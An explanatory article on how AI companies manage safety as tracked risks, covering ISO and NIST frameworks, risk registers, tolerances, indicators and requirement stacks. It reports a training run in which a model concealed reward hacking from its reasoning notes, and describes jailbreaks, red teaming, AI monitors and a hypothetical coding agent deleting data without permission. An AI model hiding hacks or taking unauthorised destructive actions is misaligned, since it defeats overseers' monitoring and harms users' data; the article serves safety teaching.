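# How AI companies turn safety and robustness into managed risks, requirements and assigned responsibilities

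## Safety and robustness as risks that a company manages

AI risk management means finding out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system could cause harm, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and keeping the risk under that level for as long as the system is in use. Aircraft makers and banks have long kept lists of what could go wrong, with a limit and a named person responsible for each item. AI companies now do something similar, including the few frontier developers that train the most capable general-purpose models. Much of this work concerns safety and robustness. Safety is about the harm a system may cause. Robustness is how well the system keeps meeting its requirements when inputs or conditions change, including under deliberate attack.

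### Harm, hazard and risk

Suppose a father asks the chat assistant on a pharmacy chain's website how many painkiller tablets he can give his daughter. The assistant replies with the adult dose, and the girl falls ill. Her illness is the harm. The hazard is the state or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, in this case a tendency to output adult doses when the patient is a child. This hazard could go months without hurting anyone, because most parents also read the leaflet in the box. Risk accounts for this by combining how likely the harm is with how severe it would be.

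A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. The chain could show the printed leaflet whenever a question mentions a dose, or pass such questions to a pharmacist. Both safeguards would miss some questions, such as "can she have another one?", which mentions neither a dose nor an age. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is the residual risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines residual risk as the sum of all unmitigated risks, and wants organisations to document it for both the companies that acquire an AI system and the people who use it.

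General management standards use "risk" to mean any deviation from an organisation's objectives, good or bad, while safety standards use it only for bad outcomes. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2024), usually known as ISO/IEC 23894, warns about confusing the two meanings. (ISO is the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC is its electrical counterpart.) Under the broad meaning, a manager can weigh the extra sales from a fast launch against the chance that a child is poisoned and call the total acceptable. Safety work needs the narrow meaning because it keeps the chance of harm as a separate figure.

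### Why a robust system can be unsafe

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, covers three properties in one of its AI principles, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*. The principle describes robustness as the ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, including digital security risks. The OECD calls the three properties interlinked and gives the example of connected cars, where a weakness in digital security can make the vehicle dangerous to drive. A system can still have one of these properties and lack another, and the pharmacy assistant can fail in two quite different ways.

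Suppose an assistant's written requirement is to state the maximum adult dose of a medicine. Testers misspell the question, ask it in five languages and try to trick the assistant into giving another answer, but the reply never changes. The assistant passes any test of robustness, and making it more robust would only make it give the same wrong answer more reliably. It remains unsafe for children because the requirement is wrong.

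Now suppose the company fixes the requirement, tests the new version on English questions about one medicine at a time, and finds no dangerous errors. Then a customer asks about a cold remedy and a painkiller that contain the same drug, and the assistant approves a full dose of each. The test results were accurate, but only for the kind of question tested. NIST's framework for AI risk has separate items for this problem. NIST wants organisations to document how far results carry over beyond the conditions in which they developed the system, and to show that the system can fail safely when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. For the pharmacy, failing safely could mean sending any question about two products at once to a human.

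Security means protecting the system from people who deliberately attack it, for instance to steal customers' chats or alter the table of doses. It overlaps with robustness, since a robust system has to keep working under attack. But an assistant that no outsider can tamper with may still give a child the adult dose. In May 2026 more than 400 people from government, industry and universities met to discuss how organisations should handle AI incidents. The summary in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) separates attacks that target AI systems from harms through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US agencies to use in place of "AI". For now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, it refers to the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI.

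The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public bodies that build or buy AI, likewise has separate categories for technical robustness, for security, and for risks to people and the environment. One wrong dose could belong in all three. Recording it in each is tedious but useful, because a robustness problem may need better tests, a security problem tighter access, and a risk to people a corrected requirement.

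### What changes when a worry becomes a business risk

Suppose researchers show that chat models stop following their instructions when a user puts a request inside a story. The finding is about chat models in general, and other researchers may dispute or extend it. It doesn't require anyone at a pharmacy chain that uses such a model to act.

When somebody enters a safety problem in a company's risk register, the list of identified risks that it maintains, the entry has to concern a particular product. For example, customers may use stories to get dosing advice that the assistant should withhold. The company sets a risk tolerance, the level of this risk that it has decided not to exceed, so people can agree on what counts as good enough before they are under pressure to launch. The entry also includes a risk owner, a named person who must keep the risk within that limit, and a budget, which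 somebody has to take from other work. It has a review date so that people don't assume the problem went away because nobody mentioned it.

Risk registers also bring technical risks to executives' attention. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST guide, describes how registers kept by technical teams feed a risk profile for the whole enterprise. According to NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), this lets executives compare technical risks with all the others in financial, mission and reputational terms, and divide money between them. NIST lists AI among the technologies that the draft covers and is taking comments until 7 December 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a US bank regulator, has likewise given its examiners a framework for judging how banks use AI in ordinary business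 such as lending, payments and fraud detection. Its headings are risk classification, accountability, performance monitoring and internal audit, which are all familiar topics in bank examinations.

Translating safety into financial, mission and reputational terms has a drawback, because all three measure damage to the organisation. The sick child is recorded as a compensation claim and a week of bad press, and a harm that nobody can trace back to the company may hardly be recorded at all. The OECD's due diligence guidance for responsible AI instead asks enterprises to identify the adverse impacts that their AI systems could have, using sources that include workers, affected communities and complaints. A company can use both approaches, provided that its risk register scores harm to outsiders separately from harm to itself.

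Another drawback of a risk register is that it works better for risks people can score, and there are no accident statistics for the most serious concerns about advanced AI. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and to consider ways to track risks for which no metric exists yet. This keeps those risks on the register but sets no limit for them, so it is easy to postpone dealing with them.

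### The ISO 31000 cycle

Most of these frameworks follow the same procedure, which comes from ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), and applies to any kind of risk in any industry.

An organisation first sets the context by deciding what it is assessing, for whom, and by what criteria it will judge a risk to be significant. For AI, ISO/IEC add an inventory of every place where the organisation develops or uses AI systems, which can reveal systems the company had overlooked, such as a chatbot bought by its marketing department. Next, the organisation identifies risks, ideally with people from several professions, because a pharmacist will think of the two products with the same ingredient when a software engineer probably won't.

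Then it analyses each risk by estimating its likelihood and severity. In the British *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, teams score both from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A likelihood of 1 means a probability under 5%, 2 means 5% to 20%, and 5 means more than 80%. Impact ranges from negligible to catastrophic. If the chain rates the likelihood of a serious dosing injury at 2 and its impact at 4, the risk score is 8.

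The chain evaluates the risk by comparing that 8 with its limit. If the limit is 4, the score is too high and the chain must treat the risk. The toolkit lists four options: avoid the risk by dropping the feature, reduce it, transfer it to a third party, or accept it if it is already within tolerance. The chain chooses the leaflet safeguard, which lowers the likelihood to level 1 and leaves a residual score of 4, equal to the limit.

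Multiplying likelihood by severity is easy to teach, but it hides important differences between risks. A 4% chance and a one-in-a-million chance both get a likelihood score of 1, so the pharmacy chain can't record further progress once a risk falls below 5%. A rare catastrophe (1 times 5) gets the same score as an almost certain but trivial problem (5 times 1). Teams may weight the scores by how much a kind of risk matters to them, but no weight separates 4% from one in a million. That is probably acceptable for a pharmacy, but not for a frontier developer worried about its model helping somebody build a weapon, because the developer needs to know how far below 5% the probability is.

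Monitoring is the last step and leads back to the first. AI systems change after release through new data, updated models and unplanned uses, and according to the toolkit's guidance, there is no final version to validate against. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a proof that supports a shift in AI security towards continuous monitoring and updating. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Throughout all the steps, the company also consults the people concerned and keeps records.

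ISO reviewed the 2018 edition of *Risk management — Guidelines* in 2023 and confirmed it without change. That edition remains in force, but a third edition is being prepared to replace it. The third edition is now a committee draft, and ISO closed comments on it on 1 March 2026.

### What the AI frameworks add

ISO/IEC 23894 closely follows ISO 31000, the general risk management standard. It keeps the same clause structure and adds remarks on AI, though in several places it only refers the reader back to ISO 31000. The additions concern unusual features of AI: systems that keep learning after release, a short history from which to estimate likelihood, and affected groups that can turn out larger than anyone foresaw. Because some AI technologies are complex and hard to predict, it also recommends particular attention to risk management in each AI project, with lessons passed up to higher levels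 of the organization. All of its provisions are guidance. European standards bodies adopted the 2023 text unchanged in February 2024.

The American counterpart is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is voluntary and applies to any sector. It sorts the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture, and applies throughout. "Map" establishes what the system is for, whom it could harm and how much risk the organisation tolerates. "Measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers decisions, starting with whether development or deployment should go ahead. The framework overlaps heavily with ISO 31000, but NIST covers the organisation around the risk process more fully and lists the qualities of a trustworthy system, including safety, security and resilience, fairness and privacy. In July 2024 NIST added a profile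 for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is still current. NIST has posted an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure on the framework's web page, and states there that a revision of the framework is under way. Part of that revision is political, because the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. This could change the wording of the framework's functions, since NIST asks for teams that are diverse in demographics as well as expertise under both "govern" and "map".

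ISO/IEC 42001 differs in that it sets requirements an outside auditor can check a company against. It covers the AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, assessments and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. The text dates from 2023 and was adopted as a European standard in March 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2026). A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the auditors. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, from the British standards body BSI, describes certification as a new market and sets out the expertise that certifiers' staff need.

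A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore evidence about the company and only indirectly about its products. The pharmacy chain could have a documented policy, a trained team and a yearly management review, pass its audit, and still have an assistant that gives adult doses to children. In a table comparing its own framework with the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, NIST matches the framework's requirement that residual risk stay within tolerance to items on risk assessment, testing, monitoring and event logs, all of which are processes. The company has to set the limit. Under ISO/IEC 23894, too, the governing body decides how much risk the organisation will take, and management identifies, assesses and treats the risks.

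### Four meanings of "responsible"

After the girl falls ill, people at the chain will use the word "responsible" in at least four senses. An engineer was responsible for the dose filter because it was their assigned task. The head of online services was responsible because they answer for the result, so the board will want an explanation from them, whoever did the work. The model's supplier was responsible because it caused the harm by shipping an update last Tuesday that broke the filter. And a court may hold the chain legally responsible and order it to pay, although none of its employees wrote any part of the model.

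If a company confuses these meanings and assumes that the engineer who had the task is also the one who is answerable, it overlooks the manager who cut the testing budget. The frameworks mostly deal with the first two meanings. NIST asks organisations to document roles and lines of communication, which settles who has which task, and asks executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, which settles who is answerable. ISO/IEC add that top management should name people with the authority to address the risks, as well as people responsible for the risk process. Without that authority, a risk owner might have to answer for the assistant without being able to switch it off.

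Companies can transfer liability more readily than other kinds of responsibility. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* describes risk transfer as moving liability and responsibility to the third party best placed to manage the risk. A contract can determine which company pays for an injury, but it cannot change who caused it, and it makes another injury less likely only if the new party does the task better than the old one did. Even the division of tasks between companies is unsettled. After its workshop on AI incidents, NIST listed the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying.

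## How a safety concern becomes a tracked risk with a limit

A frontier developer that worries about criminals using its model to attack a bank or a power grid needs a limit stated as a probability, because scores from 1 to 5 are too coarse. It also needs measurements that its staff can take often enough to notice when it is about to exceed that limit.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe how to get from a safety concern to measurements. Most of them work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, and they borrow heavily from aviation and nuclear power. One of their main criticisms is that none of the safety frameworks frontier developers had published by early 2025 states a clear risk tolerance. The frameworks tie safeguards to risk tiers, so a more capable model gets stronger safeguards, but developers haven't specified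 how much risk may remain once those safeguards are in place. Campos and colleagues warn that risk can therefore gradually increase as models improve, while the safeguards become less and less adequate.

### Finding the ways a model could do harm

One safety concern is that a criminal gang will use a company's model to carry out a cyberattack. Developers start from a list of risks that researchers have already described. Under the framework, they may drop a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and they have to write down why. AI-assisted cyberattacks would easily stay on the list.

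Published lists leave out routes to harm that nobody has thought of yet. Campos and colleagues want companies to look for these through extensive open-ended red teaming, in which testers play the attacker without having to keep to preset categories. Staff and outside experts both take part, and the company commits not to suppress the outsiders' findings.

Their example of such a discovery is long context, a model's ability to take in very long inputs. A risk analysis may assume that a model can help with dangerous biology only if it learned the biology in training, but a user can supply the knowledge in documents. In the gang's case, testers might find that the model knows nothing about a water company's control software until one of them pastes in the manufacturer's manual and asks where to begin. The AI company would then have to analyse a route it had left out. Such testing can turn up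 many oddities, so the framework has a triage stage, and only findings that hold up and could lead to serious damage get a full analysis.

### Listing the steps from model to damage

A risk model is a step-by-step account of how a hazard could lead to harm, detailed enough to quantify each step. Nuclear engineers build theirs from event trees, which start with something going wrong and follow what could happen next, and fault trees, which start with the disaster and work back to its possible causes.

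In short form, the gang scenario has four steps. The gang plans a very large attack and asks the model for help. The gang gets past the safeguards. The model provides help without which the attack would have failed. The attack then causes more than $1 billion in damage.

The likelihood of the whole chain is hard to estimate directly, but a threat analyst may be able to estimate how many gangs try, and a red team can measure how often its own attempts get past the safeguards. The list also shows where a safeguard could act. For instance, identity checks on customers would reduce the number of attempts, and filters would stop some of the rest.

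### A limit and two indicators

The company then sets its risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues prefer to express this as a probability and a severity per unit of time, such as less than a given chance per year of a given dollar amount of damage. If people can't agree on a dollar value for the harm, Campos and colleagues accept a description of the harm with a probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure.

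No one can directly measure the chance of a billion-dollar attack, so the company tracks two proxies. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, approximates the size of a risk. A key control indicator, such as the share of testers' attempts that get past the filters, approximates how well a safeguard works. If the key risk indicator reaches a certain threshold, the key control indicator must reach a matching one. In a fictional example from the framework, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, requires a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Campos and colleagues concede that such a precise link was hard to establish with the methods of early 2025.

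A second example, with invented numbers throughout, shows where the pairs come from. A company decides to tolerate a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of the billion-dollar attack. It expects 20 serious attempts a year to use its model. In each, there is a 5% chance that the model would give decisive help if the safeguards failed, and a 2% chance that an attack with such help does that much damage. If the safeguards fail in a share *f* of attempts, the expected number of such attacks per year is

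20 × 0.05 × 0.02 × *f* = 0.02 × *f*

When the expected number of attacks is this small, it is almost equal to the chance of at least one attack. To keep it at or below 0.001, the safeguards may fail in at most 5% of attempts (*f* ≤ 0.05). If the company then trains a better model that raises the chance of decisive help from 5% to 25%, the expected number becomes 0.1 × *f*, and the safeguards may fail in at most 1% of attempts.

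Fixing any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determines the third. There are few safeguards against the worst risks, so Campos and colleagues expect capability to be the main thing developers can vary. They want a company that can't meet the safeguard threshold to pause development until it can.

Lowering the limit on the failure rate from 5% to 1% means running about five times as many tests. If testers run 59 independent simulated attacks and none gets past the safeguards, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. To be as confident that it is below 1%, the company needs 299 attacks with no successes. Each attack has to be a whole campaign, because a gang whose first request fails will rephrase it. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of ten independent tries would succeed almost 10% of the time.

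Failures also tend to cluster. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) that always works, the safeguards fail in every attempt until the company fixes the problem. If attempts are spread evenly over the year, four days of these failures would exceed a limit of 1% of the year's attempts.

Thieves who copied the model could run it without any filters. With the stronger model and the same 20 attempts, the chance of the billion-dollar attack would then be about 1 in 10 per year, so even a 1% chance of theft would use up the whole tolerance. Campos and colleagues therefore want separate indicators for containment, which includes protection against theft, and for the safeguards on a model in use. They compare the tolerance to a budget that the developer divides among different capabilities and their dangers.

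### The entry in the risk register

Campos and colleagues suggest six fields for each risk in the register: the owner, the level of risk before and after safeguards, the key risk indicators, the safeguards with their key control indicators, how the two kinds of indicator are paired, and an action plan. The entry below fills these in for the invented company and adds rows for the risk, the tolerance and the status. The stronger model is still in testing, while the weaker one is already on the market.

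| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A criminal gang uses our model in a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage |
| Risk owner | Head of misuse prevention (by name) |
| Risk tolerance | 1 in 1,000 per year |
| Risk before safeguards, riskiest model | About 1 in 10 per year (new model, in testing) |
| Residual risk, riskiest model | About 3 in 1,000 per year |
| Key risk indicators | Score on unpublished attack tasks: 71% (released model: 44%). Serious attempts to use the model: 20 per year |
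| Safeguards and key control indicator | Training to refuse, input and output filters, account checks. Testers got through in 9 of 300 simulated campaigns (3%) |
| Pairing of indicators | From a score of 40%, safeguards may fail in at most 5% of attempts; from 70%, in at most 1% |
| Action plan | Second output filter by 15 January, with four engineers from the product team. Then 300 new campaigns, none of which may succeed |
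| Status | Above tolerance. Release on hold |

Management should first see that the new model's residual risk is three times the limit. The safeguards fail 3% of the time for both the new model and the released one, but for the released model this leaves a residual risk of 6 in 10,000, well within tolerance. The risk is higher for the new model because it is better at hacking. A manager who looked only at the filters' performance would have had no reason to stop the release.

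Management can also use the entry to compare its options. It can pay for safeguards that fail in only 1% of attempts, as the action plan proposes. With the present safeguards, it would have to reduce either the chance of decisive help to about 8% or the number of attempts from 20 to 6, perhaps by selling the model only to customers whose identity it has checked. It could also leave the model unreleased. Raising the tolerance would cost less than any of these, and setting the limit early is meant to guard against that temptation.

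Campos and colleagues call the number of attempts an external indicator because it depends on what criminals do. If it doubles, the allowed failure rate for the safeguards halves, even though neither the model nor the filters have changed.

### When training spoils an indicator

An indicator reliably tracks a risk only as long as nobody trains the model to improve the indicator. One such risk is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the grading without doing the task, for instance by writing a program that prints the expected test results without computing them. The notes a model writes before its answer often mention such hacks, so the number of mentions looks like a good key risk indicator. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to these notes.

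Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quoted the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% at the end.

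If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46. A risk register based on the wording would have shown the problem shrinking by more than half.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since models can also learn more hacks in ordinary training. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

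The invented company could make the same mistake with its new filter. If engineers train the filter on the 300 campaigns the testers have already run, it will probably stop all nine that got through, and the failure rate in the register will drop to zero, but a gang with a tenth method would still get in. The action plan therefore calls for new campaigns, preferably from testers who don't share them with the engineers.

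The score on attack tasks can also mislead if training teaches the model to refuse those particular tasks while it keeps the underlying skill. Campos and colleagues want evaluations to give an upper bound on what a model can do, and evaluators to try at least as hard as an attacker would to draw out its abilities. They also want independent third parties to vet the tests and run their own.

### SaferAI's nine models of cyberattacks

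The 5%, 25% and 2% in the invented entry are made up. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate such numbers properly in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, as part of a project led by SaferAI. They built nine probabilistic models of attacks, which range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states and include data theft, ransomware and sabotage of critical infrastructure. Two pairs of models differ mainly in the size of the target, so that the researchers could see whether AI lets attackers go after larger victims.

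Each model calculates an expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Murray and colleagues estimated the probability of success by dividing an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of 14 tactics such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. The attacker has to succeed at every step in the model, so the steps' probabilities are multiplied together.

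They first estimated all these factors for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using incident data, case studies and a review by a security expert. To estimate how the factors change as AI improves, they used two benchmarks as key risk indicators. Cybench has 40 hacking exercises, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding them. Experts then estimated, for example, how many more gangs would attempt ransomware if an AI system could solve a given exercise and all the easier ones.

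Murray and colleagues approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts worked on only one of the nine models, ransomware against smaller companies. It had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so a full set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a reason. The experts discussed their differences in a workshop and then estimated again. For the other eight models, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, play five different security experts, and one human expert checked the output for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from everyone's ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses.

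With the best AI available in October 2025, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine risk models, with the largest increase in phishing. Estimated risk was higher still for an AI system that could solve every task in the benchmarks. AI models have improved greatly since October 2025, so these results don't show today's level of risk. In the other two risk models, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated risk fell below the baseline, partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers. The method also had a flaw that lowered the estimates. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which cut off extreme values and reduced the average.

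The team could compare human and simulated experts only on the one model that both had worked on. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. The language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the humans', and the gap in total risk could exceed a factor of ten. The human experts also made mistakes. One estimated a factor that AI should have raised at only a third of its baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

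The models leave out any response by defenders. They also leave out the AI company's own safeguards, on the grounds that determined attackers could get past them. Murray and colleagues say safeguards could be included by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the AI model, as *f* does in the invented example. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

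### Whether such numbers mean anything

A reasonable objection to publishing numbers with such a warning is that they are opinions in numerical form. No data link a benchmark score to the number of ransomware gangs, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they had to rely on judgement for that step. An executive who reads "3 in 1,000" in a risk register may mistake it for a measurement.

SaferAI and others who favour quantification reply that nuclear engineers were once in a similar position. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) accepts that many AI risks have no precedent and that early estimates must rely heavily on expert judgement, but points out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025),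 probabilistic analysis gained much of its influence after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which involved a combination of equipment failures and human errors that the older, deterministic analysis struggled to predict. Probabilistic analysis could handle such combinations and showed engineers which ones contributed most to the risk.

The comparison supports building risk models more than it supports trusting their totals. Nuclear analysts also have historical data, can test a valve thousands of times, and don't have to predict how it might evade the safety analysis, as they would with a criminal. Even with those advantages, the industry uses both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. An AI company could likewise keep some fixed rules, such as never releasing a model before outsiders have tested it, whatever the estimated probability.

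Murray and colleagues make the more modest and defensible claim that specific numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree, and that rough estimates can still help people compare risks and set priorities. The invented example supports this. The 20 attempts and the 2% may both be wrong, but a fivefold rise in decisive help still requires a fivefold cut in the failure rate. The example doesn't establish that 1% is low enough, however. If the true risk is ten times the estimate, the limit should have been 0.1%, and the company would need almost 3,000 campaigns without a success to show that it had met that limit.

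### Who should set the tolerance

In aviation, the government sets the limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the risk tolerance for AI too, through a democratic process. Until they do, companies set it, even if unintentionally, because every choice of safeguards implies some level of acceptable risk. Outsiders mostly can't tell what that level is. Under the framework, developers should therefore state their tolerance openly, consult the public, and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

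In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to a similar view in *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026). It argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The first of the ten gaps it finds in British arrangements for AI safety is that nobody has defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on the companies' cooperation. If its assessment differs from a company's, the company doesn't have to act.

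Letting companies set the limit has some merit. They know their models best and can revise a threshold within days when a new model turns out to be more capable than they expected. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee itself says that regulation will have to become more flexible to keep up. It also notes that most of the strongest models come from American and Chinese firms outside Britain's jurisdiction, so a British limit might have little effect on them.

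But these arguments mostly support letting companies estimate the risks. Knowing how likely an attack is doesn't entitle a company to decide how much of that risk other people should bear, especially when the company earns the revenue and a hospital or a water utility suffers the damage. Companies also can't set a sensible limit on the total risk on their own. If ten developers each keep to a limit of a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a billion-dollar attack, the public faces a yearly chance of about 1 in 100, a figure that wouldn't appear in any of their risk registers.

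## How a risk limit is broken down into layers of requirements

Engineers can't tell what to build from a limit in a risk register alone. Suppose a company sells a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on customers' computers. The agent occasionally deletes or overwrites data without permission, which the company calls an unauthorised destructive action. The company decides to tolerate at most 50 of these a year across all its customers. It expects the agent to carry out 50 million tasks a year, so the limit is 1 per million tasks.

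The people who train the model still can't tell how careful it has to be, because the model is only one part of the product. A permission system blocks commands the customer has forbidden, and a second AI model, called a monitor, checks the remaining commands before they run. To divide the work among these parts, the company needs a requirement stack, which is a set of requirements arranged in layers. Engineers derive each layer from the one above and meet it by meeting the one below.

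### The stack for a coding agent

The table shows a shortened stack for this product. All the requirements are invented.

| Line | Layer | Requirement | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company policy | At most 50 unauthorised destructive actions a year | Risk register, customer contracts | Incident reports |
| 2 | Safety goal for the product | At most 1 per million tasks | Line 1, forecast of 50 million tasks a year | Results for lines 3, 4 and 5 combined |
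| 3 | System: model's share | The model attempts such an action in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks | Line 2 | Simulated tasks |
| 4 | System: permission system's share | The permission system lets through at most 2% of attempts | Line 2 | Replayed attempts |
| 5 | System: monitor's share | The monitor misses at most 5% of attempts | Line 2 | Replayed attempts |
| 6 | Model | The model asks the user before it deletes anything that it didn't create in the same task | Line 3 | Tests in which deletion is a tempting shortcut |
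| 7 | Data and training | Training tasks include such shortcuts for every type of database the agent supports | Line 6 | Audit of the training tasks |
| 8 | Monitoring in use | The service logs every command and the data it affects | Lines 3, 4 and 5 | Weekly check of the logs |

Derivation means working out a lower requirement from a higher one, as the company did when it divided 50 actions by 50 million tasks. Allocation means giving a share of a requirement to a particular part of the system. Lines 3 to 5 allocate the safety goal to the model, the permission system and the monitor:

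1/1,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 1/1,000,000

In a million tasks, the model makes 1,000 attempts. The permission system lets 20 through, and the monitor misses 1 of the 20.

The company could have split the limit differently. If it trained the model to attempt a destructive action in only 1 in 10,000 tasks, the permission system could let through 20% of those attempts. Customers would be interrupted less often, but the company would rely more on the model, the part it understands least.

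Splitting the limit also reduces the number of test tasks needed. Testers would need about 3 million tasks without a destructive action to be 95% confident that the whole product meets its goal, but only about 3,000 tasks without an attempted one to be equally confident that the model meets its share. The limits lower in the stack still depend on the forecast in line 2. If customers run 500 million tasks a year, a limit of 50 destructive actions a year allows only 1 per 10 million tasks, and the company has to tighten those lower limits.

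### When one cause defeats two safeguards

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, which means the monitor must be as likely to catch the 20 attempts that got past the permission system as it would be to catch the other 980.

Suppose both safeguards use the same inventory to check whether a database is a test copy or in live use. One of the customer's employees turns a test database into a live one and forgets to update the inventory. Later the agent, whose task is to clear out old test data, tries to delete that database. The permission system and the monitor both allow the command because the inventory still lists the database as a test copy.

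If this shared cause is behind 10% of attempts, then out of the 1,000 attempts in a million tasks, nothing stops 100. The safeguards handle the other 900 as well as they did in testing. The number of destructive actions per million tasks is

100 + 900 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 100.9

This is about 100 times the limit, or roughly 5,000 destructive actions a year instead of the 50 the company had planned for. A better monitor would hardly help, because even catching everything in the other 900 attempts would only reduce the number from 100.9 to 100.

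Forgotten labels could account for 10% of the attempts even if few databases are mislabelled, because a wrong label helps cause the attempt. An agent clearing out test data mostly leaves live databases alone when they are labelled correctly.

Testing each safeguard separately might not reveal the problem. With the shared cause included, the permission system lets through 11.8% of attempts and the monitor misses 14.5%, so the tests that measured 2% and 5% must have used an accurate inventory. Even if 2% and 5% were correct for real use, the safeguards could still fail on the same attempts. In the worst case, the monitor would miss everything the permission system let through, allowing 20 destructive actions per million tasks.

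The company can also set a limit for shared causes of failure. A cause that defeats both safeguards in 1 in 1,000 attempts would use up the whole tolerance, even if the safeguards never failed in any other way. The company might therefore limit such failures to 1 in 2,000 attempts and lower the monitor's limit from 5% to 2.5% to keep the total within the tolerance. The limit on shared causes applies to the whole system, so neither the permission team nor the monitoring team could meet it alone, and neither would be likely to think of it.

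### Following a requirement up and down

Traceability means recording links from each requirement up to the reason for it and down to the evidence that the system meets it. In the coding agent's stack, the last two columns contain these links. If the company replaces the monitor with a cheaper model, the old test results for line 5 no longer apply. Since line 2 depends on line 5, the company also loses its evidence that the product meets its safety goal. Without the links, the team might run a general accuracy test on the new monitor, see a good score and release it.

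The links also expose gaps. A requirement with no reason above it may be left over from a feature the company dropped, in which case it wastes testers' time. If there is no evidence below a requirement, the company has not shown that the system meets it.

In fields such as driverless cars and medical diagnosis, people outside the company also need to see how the layers of requirements connect. *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues) describes how a manufacturer argues that its system is acceptably safe. The manufacturer breaks that claim down into narrower ones, such as that the software tests are complete, and supports each with specific evidence, such as a test report. A regulator or independent assessor then examines the argument, so the evidence has to be clearly traceable to the system's safety properties.

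A traceability link records only that somebody believed one requirement would help to meet another, and that person may have been wrong. For example, the team can document that the training tasks in line 7 are meant to make the model ask before deleting, but the model may still delete without asking.

### What EU law puts at the top

For some AI systems in the European Union, the top layer comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems. Such systems include AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and AI for sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification and recruitment (Annex III). Most coding agents are in neither group.

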